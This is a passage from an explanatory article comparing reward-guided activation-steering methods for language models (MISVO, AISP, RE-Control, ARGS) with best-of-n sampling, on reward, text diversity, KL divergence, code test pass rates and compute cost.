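Entesari and colleagues used the half-variance formula to keep edits from changing the model more than necessary. Their method, MISVO, doesn't use one steering vector for the whole text. It learns a separate vector for each token position, and starts again for every prompt:

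1. The software draws 16 or 32 drafts. In the first round the vectors are zero, so these drafts come from the unmodified model.
2. A reward model or a set of tests scores each draft.
3. The software adjusts the vectors to make the tokens in the better drafts more likely and those in the worse drafts less likely.
4. It also shrinks the vectors, mostly in the directions that cost the most KL divergence.
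5. After 16 or 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring draft from any round.

For step 4, the variance of the logit changes is

V = uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(π) − ππᵀ)W

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to a change in u. The software estimates F from the first round of drafts and reuses it. The researchers proved that, for small edits, this penalty pushes the vectors in nearly the same direction as a penalty on the KL divergence of the whole text. The error grows with the square of the edit's size, so the two directions may differ substantially for large edits.

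They compared MISVO with best-of-n and with AISP, which Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*. AISP adds random noise to the same activations and, from round to round, shifts the noise towards values that led to high rewards. It returns the best draft from any round. All three methods drew 256 drafts per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones.

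The first task was to answer 500 open-ended prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Each cell gives the average reward, then diversity.

| Model | Best-of-n | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion | 8.70, 0.688 | 9.09, 0.726 | 9.29, 0.719 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9.10, 0.721 | 9.27, 0.741 | 9.56, 0.728 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.78, 0.700 | 11.07, 0.757 | 10.80, 0.716 |
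| Phi-4, 14 billion | 9.81, 0.718 | 10.00, 0.769 | 10.25, 0.735 |

Diversity here measures how little a reply repeats itself. It is the share of two-token sequences that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three-token and four-token sequences. A ten-token sentence repeated ten times would score about 0.001. Both editing methods scored slightly higher than best-of-n on every model, so their final replies were, if anything, less repetitive.

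The average could still hide rare failures. If 1% of the replies were loops, diversity would fall by only about 0.007, which is within the variation between runs for some of the methods. The researchers also measured coherence, the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the reply, and MISVO's scores were within 0.02 of those for best-of-n. Coherence measures relevance, so neither it nor diversity shows whether the sentences were grammatical.

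The second task was to write programs for 120 problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, with the share of tests passed as the reward. MISVO passed 73.9% with LFM2.5, against 70.3% for best-of-n, and 76.1% against 73.9% with Gemma. With Llama, both passed 73.3%. Phi-4 wasn't tested on this task. These gains are stronger evidence than the higher rewards on the first task, where the same reward model both guided the edits and scored the results. But results from separate runs varied by two or three percentage points, about as much as the gains.

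### Further than best-of-n can go

Entesari and colleagues also measured how far each final edit moved LFM2.5's token probabilities on 100 prompts. The best-of-n row uses the upper limit that Beirami and colleagues proved, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Method | Reward | Length of the edit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| The same edits with no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
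| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | – | at most 4.55 |
| Penalty estimated from the drafts' KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on the edit's length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty cut the KL divergence by more than two-thirds, and the reward still went up. But the remaining divergence, 47.5 nats, was over ten times the limit for best-of-256. By the best-of-n formula, reaching that divergence would take about 10²¹ drafts (ln n ≈ 48.5).

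Much of the difference comes from small changes adding up across tokens. Replies could have up to 512 tokens, and 47.5 nats spread over 512 tokens is only 0.093 nats per token, slightly less than doubling the probability of "carrot" adds in the gardener example. Best-of-n chooses once among whole texts, so its limit is 4.55 nats regardless of their length.

The length of an edit is a poor guide to how much it harms fluency. AISP's edits were almost eight times as long as MISVO's and harmed fluency six times as much. If the harm depended only on the square of the length, it would have been about 60 times as much. Random noise probably spreads much of its length over directions that hardly affect the likely tokens, although the half-variance formula isn't accurate for edits this large.

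The figures for edits and for best-of-n don't measure quite the same thing. For edits, the researchers took texts written by the unmodified model and compared the edited and original probabilities at each token. The full KL divergence uses texts written by the edited model, where the edit may change the probabilities by a larger or smaller amount, so the true figure for MISVO could be higher or lower than 47.5. The 47.5 figure also describes the final edit, while the returned draft may come from an earlier round.

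Kanai and colleagues measured AISP on text from the edited model, with one reply of up to 128 tokens for each of 100 prompts. With a weak penalty, the divergence ranged from 19.3 to 140.9 nats depending on the setting, but the average reward barely changed, staying between −2.12 and −2.15. A stronger penalty kept the divergence to 2.98 nats, below the limit of 5.93 for best-of-1,024, but the reward fell to −3.37.

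In both papers, the edits with the highest rewards went well beyond best-of-n's limit. Best-of-n's guarantee against broken text therefore doesn't apply to the edited drafts, though this doesn't prove that the edits damaged the text.

### What choosing the best draft can hide

MISVO and AISP are partly resampling methods, because they return the best of all the drafts they produce. Suppose that an edit breaks 90% of 256 drafts at random. About 26 sound drafts would remain, and the method would return one of them if its reward model gave broken text low scores. The diversity of the returned replies would look normal even though most edited drafts were broken.

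The reward curves for LFM2.5 give some idea of the typical draft. The average reward of MISVO's drafts rose over the rounds, so the edits generally improved the drafts by the reward model's standards. AISP's average fell in later rounds. Entesari and colleagues say this is consistent with steering too hard, though the fall alone doesn't establish the cause. The final scores don't show the decline because they use the best reward so far, which can't fall.

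A cleaner comparison would have people rate the fluency of one random draft from the last round and one from the unmodified model. Neither paper on these methods reports this test. Dathathri and colleagues' results come closest because they include single edited drafts as well as selected ones.

AISP's own tests included a judge other than the reward model. Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024 in 12 combinations of model, dataset and reward model, and AISP earned a higher average reward in all 12. GPT-4 then judged 100 pairs of replies for each combination on qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. It chose AISP more often in nine combinations and best-of-1,024 more often in one, and the other two were ties. Some margins were tiny, such as 35.3% to 34.3%. AISP's selected replies can't often have been incoherent, or GPT-4 would have chosen best-of-1,024 more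 often, but GPT-4 didn't score fluency separately.

One reason for their quality may be that the noise usually didn't change the next token. In the early rounds, it changed the model's first choice at only about 10% of tokens. The share rose later, but even a large edit didn't change every token.

### Control without a choice of drafts

Kanai and colleagues also tested RE-Control, which edits the same activations but doesn't choose among finished drafts. It trains a network to predict the final reward and, at each token, adjusts the activation to raise that prediction. In eight of the 12 combinations, diversity was between 0.78 and 0.86, about as high as for best-of-n. In the other four it was 0.347, 0.282, 0.072 and 0.00003, and text with the last score is almost all repetition. Diversity for best-of-n never fell below 0.69.

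These collapses are the strongest sign in the newer papers that edits can fail in a way best-of-n doesn't. The cause could be a badly trained or tuned predictor, since the same method was stable elsewhere. But the method may have been stable there partly because it changed the model so little. In a test on 100 prompts from one of the datasets, RE-Control moved the model by only 0.17 nats, and its rewards were below those of best-of-n in all 12 combinations.

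Another method in the comparison, ARGS, damaged the text without editing any activations. It adds a reward model's score to the logit of each candidate token and picks the token with the highest total. In one combination, the text hardly repeated itself (diversity was 0.933) but had almost nothing to do with the prompt (similarity between prompt and reply was 0.025, against 0.658 for best-of-n). Kanai and colleagues attribute ARGS's low rewards to a reward model built to judge whole replies, not single tokens. The result suggests that a poor score applied at every token can harm the text as much as a poor edit.

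Random edits, however, did no visible harm. One version of best-of-n added fresh noise to the last activation at each token and then picked the most likely token instead of sampling. Its rewards and diversity were close to those of ordinary best-of-n. Ordinary sampling is mathematically the same as adding random (Gumbel) noise to every logit and picking the highest, so an edit that is random and new at each token can act much like sampling, unlike a fixed steering vector.

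Computer code allows another comparison because software can check its syntax. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) steers a model so that its drafts differ from each other. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters wrote tests for programs. About 93% of the tests had correct syntax under ordinary sampling restricted to the most likely tokens, compared with 79% under steering. But the steered tests ran about 35% of the lines in the programs, compared with 4% to 5% for the ordinary ones.

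The edit roughly tripled the rate of syntax errors but was still far more useful than plain sampling. Discarding invalid tests would fix most of the damage and would take about 1.3 drafts for each valid test. Prose has no equally simple check for grammar and sense. The paper didn't compare steering with resampling that selects for coverage, so it doesn't show how well resampling could have done with a suitable score.

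### Equal drafts, unequal computing costs

Drawing the same number of drafts doesn't make the comparison equal in time or memory. Entesari and colleagues measured both on one graphics processor, with 256 drafts for each prompt:

| Method | LFM2.5: time | LFM2.5: memory | Gemma 3: time | Gemma 3: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 24 s | 3.7 GB | 79 s | 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43 s | 3.5 GB | 196 s | 10.5 GB |
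| MISVO | 49 s | 10.7 GB | 167 s | 38.8 GB |

MISVO took about twice as long as best-of-n and used about three times as much memory. In that time, best-of-n could have drawn around 500 drafts, which would have raised its KL limit only from 4.55 to about 5.24 nats. The researchers didn't test whether the extra drafts would have closed the gap in reward.

Most of the extra time seems to come from working in rounds. Best-of-n can draw all its drafts at once, but each round of editing needs the scores from the one before. Kanai and colleagues found that the calculations for AISP's edits added only 1% to the time for a round of 32 drafts. When they processed several prompts of similar length together, AISP took 7.4 seconds per prompt, against 6.8 for best-of-32. A company answering many requests could therefore avoid much of the delay, though a person waiting for one reply would still have to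 wait for the rounds to run in sequence.

In the 2019 comparison, by contrast, editing probably needed more computation than resampling. To edit for sentiment, the software made ten adjustments at every token, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. One edited draft therefore took at least 20 passes per token, compared with 10 for ten ordinary drafts. Resampling also produced the more fluent text.
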